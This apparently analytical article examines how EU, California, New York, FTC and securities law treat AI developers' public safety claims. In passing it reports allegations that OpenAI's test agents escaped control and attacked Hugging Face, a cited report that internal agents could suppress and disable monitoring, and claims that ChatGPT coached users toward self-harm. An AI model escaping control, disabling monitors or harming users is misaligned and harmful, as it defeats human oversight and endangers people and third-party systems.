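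Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a July 2025 Code of Practice that offers one way to show they comply. Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model when they release it. They must use it to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also include any reports by independent outside evaluators, or explain why there are none.

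None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues scored stated such conditions concretely. But the AI Office receives the full report, while the public gets at most a summary, so the office is well placed to compare a developer's public and private claims, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. This comparison would benefit the public only if the office acted on what it found.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
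|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | Public, at release | Public safety rules and disclosures | Full report to the AI Office, public summary if needed |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
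| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

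That rule protects the Commission rather than the public. If a developer sends the AI Office an honest report but exaggerates on its launch page, the exaggeration falls mainly under ordinary consumer law. No official approves the wording of an AI developer's safety claims, whereas the EU approves health claims on food before companies can print them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal officials have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a similar provision in a defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. In December, President Trump signed an executive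 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, still describes a federal law overriding the states' rules as a goal, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so such a law would override it. CSIS also finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law. A federal law modeled on the modest bills might change little for the largest developers.

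### Suits under older deception laws

Most US states have long had laws against deceiving consumers, and these cover boasts as well as reassurances. Florida sued OpenAI under its own law in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, has encouraged paranoia, and has coached people to hurt themselves or others.

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. In the commentary *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, former lawyer Neely (2026) points out that the states are challenging what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety, not just arguing that the product is dangerous. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

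California sued OpenAI separately on November 16 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack, about two and a half days long, only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about.

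*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. If OpenAI made a misleading statement about its own testing, similar failures at other labs would not make that statement accurate, though they might show that the problem is hard to solve.

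Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, but his complaint is based on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the claims, and none is under SB 53. This may be partly because the unfair competition law is broader. It doesn't require that a statement concern a catastrophe, and it lets a judge order a company to change its practices and repay money. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the penalty for 400 customers would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

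Vinyas notes that most states other than California treat ChatGPT users as the victims, because OpenAI allegedly hid the incidents and what they implied about its models. California's suit focuses instead on the public and the owners of the systems that the agents attacked. The difference matters for safety communications because many people who rely on a developer's assurances have never bought anything from it. An escaped agent could harm Hugging Face, for example, even if no system card had misled the company.

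The suits may take years, but a court can order a company to produce internal emails and test records that no outside scorer could obtain. The state began its formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29. If the complaint is right that OpenAI handed over little, even a subpoena can be slow to get results.

### The rule that evidence comes first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, reports in the commentary *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the inquiry opened in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency has not said which products or statements it is examining, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

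The FTC can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. Its substantiation rule also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the harm if the claim is false and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, with a phrase such as "tests show", the company must have at least that much evidence.

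The FTC's substantiation rule comes very close to a ban on overclaims, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a statement was false, only that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it at the time. In April, for example, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, based on 198 checked reports and an extrapolation. The later counts would help Anthropic if someone called the claim false, but not under the substantiation rule, which would apply to the evidence it had in April. That evidence might have been a reasonable basis for a claim worded as a forecast.

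The rule requires a company to have evidence when it makes a claim, but not to publish that evidence. A regulator judging Anthropic's February claim about automated research would therefore consider the private examples the company showed METR, but not the months of incident-free use that followed.

Only some safety communications count as advertising. Brinsa suggests that words like "sandboxed" and "monitored" can be harmless description in one place and a testable product claim in another. A sales page that tells businesses that a company's agents run in isolated environments is an obvious target for the FTC. A long risk report written for policymakers is a less certain target, although quoting it to customers would weaken the company's argument that it isn't advertising. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can only obtain an order, then seek fines of over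 $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. SB 53 protects a developer that was honest and reasonable, but the Securities Act gives the company almost no such defense. The company's directors and banks can argue that they checked the statement carefully.

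Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing, published in early November 2026, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This was a clearer warning than the "not yet" in its August risk report, although both statements could have been accurate when written, nearly three months apart. Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to include the warning, because an investor could sue if the company left it out and the share price later fell.

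Using the word "may" could still create legal risk. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. That week, METR and Cotra both pointed out that Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold.

Even so, Anthropic's wording looks fairly defensible on the public evidence. METR's estimates fell on both sides of two, and an investor who knew that the company might cross the threshold any day would hardly have been surprised to learn that it just had. The case would be different if Anthropic's private evidence had clearly pointed above two when the filing took effect. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that even an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Outsiders can't tell whether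 Anthropic did that, because it redacted so much of METR's evidence. If investors sued and their case got far enough, they could ask a court to order the company to produce the redacted material.

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. A false reassurance about biological weapons might endanger the public for years without affecting the share price, in which case no investor would have a claim. Investors may even welcome news that worries safety researchers, such as faster progress towards automated research. The law is therefore most useful where a safety problem would also cost the company money, for example by delaying a product.

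### Whether liability makes developers quieter

Critics of SB 53 worry that companies will protect themselves by saying less, or by replacing precise claims with vague ones, because a developer that says nothing about catastrophic risk can't easily mislead anyone about it. A lawyer who reviews a draft system card gains nothing by leaving in an interesting admission, and may be blamed if a lawsuit cites it.

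The California suit gives developers some reason to worry that their disclosures will be used against them. Boone reports that the attorney general cites findings OpenAI chose to publish, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and later research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Outside evaluation could suffer too. The FTC plans to ask METR for information, according to Brinsa, and a developer that expects a regulator to read an evaluator's files may let the evaluator see less.

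Vague rules also help a developer. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by saying that its framework was ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company will rarely be caught breaking a promise to "take appropriate measures", but it might be caught if it had named a test and a score. If a developer significantly changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish a justification within 30 days. This requirement discourages quiet weakening but doesn't address frameworks that were vague from the start.

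One way to keep developers from avoiding these laws by staying silent is to require disclosure as well. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring large developers to publish a framework and a system card, and making it illegal to lie about compliance. It argued that companies could then no longer withdraw disclosures they had been making voluntarily. Anthropic already published both kinds of document, so the proposal would have burdened its less open competitors more, but the argument is still a good one. Under SB 53, large developers must summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators whenever they release a new frontier model. If they redact something, they generally have to describe and justify the redaction, and they must keep the original for five years.

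SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary has to be, so a nervous company could publish two vague paragraphs. The EU's Code of Practice handles this better because it requires developers to describe the conditions under which their justification would fail, which is hard to do without being specific.

Lawmakers can also protect careful speakers. The good-faith exception in SB 53 probably covers a researcher who honestly reports a result that later turns out to be wrong. But a company can't be sure that a court will find a statement reasonable, so its lawyers may advise against making it. A narrower safe harbor would give companies more certainty. For instance, it could protect any claim that a developer publishes with its test results and known limits, as long as the developer promptly corrects the claim when new evidence appears. US securities law has a similar rule that largely protects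 companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, though it doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

With a safe harbor like that, precision would be the cautious choice, because a developer could defend a claim that gives the 1% limit much more easily in court than a claim that its safeguards "prevent" misuse. A ban on misleading statements discourages sweeping claims, and mandatory disclosure stops the developer from saying nothing. The chilling objection is strong against a ban alone but considerably weaker if the ban is combined with detailed reporting duties.

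So far, developers have kept publishing safety information since SB 53 took effect, including Anthropic's unusually frank August risk report and OpenAI's new framework for reporting misalignment. That is mildly reassuring, but no developer is known to have paid a penalty under the law, so their lawyers have had little reason to fear it. Developers will probably learn more from the California suit. If a court holds OpenAI liable for assurances that its own records contradicted, developers will have a reason to check their claims against their records. But if OpenAI's voluntary reports turn out to be the most damaging evidence, developers may publish fewer of them.
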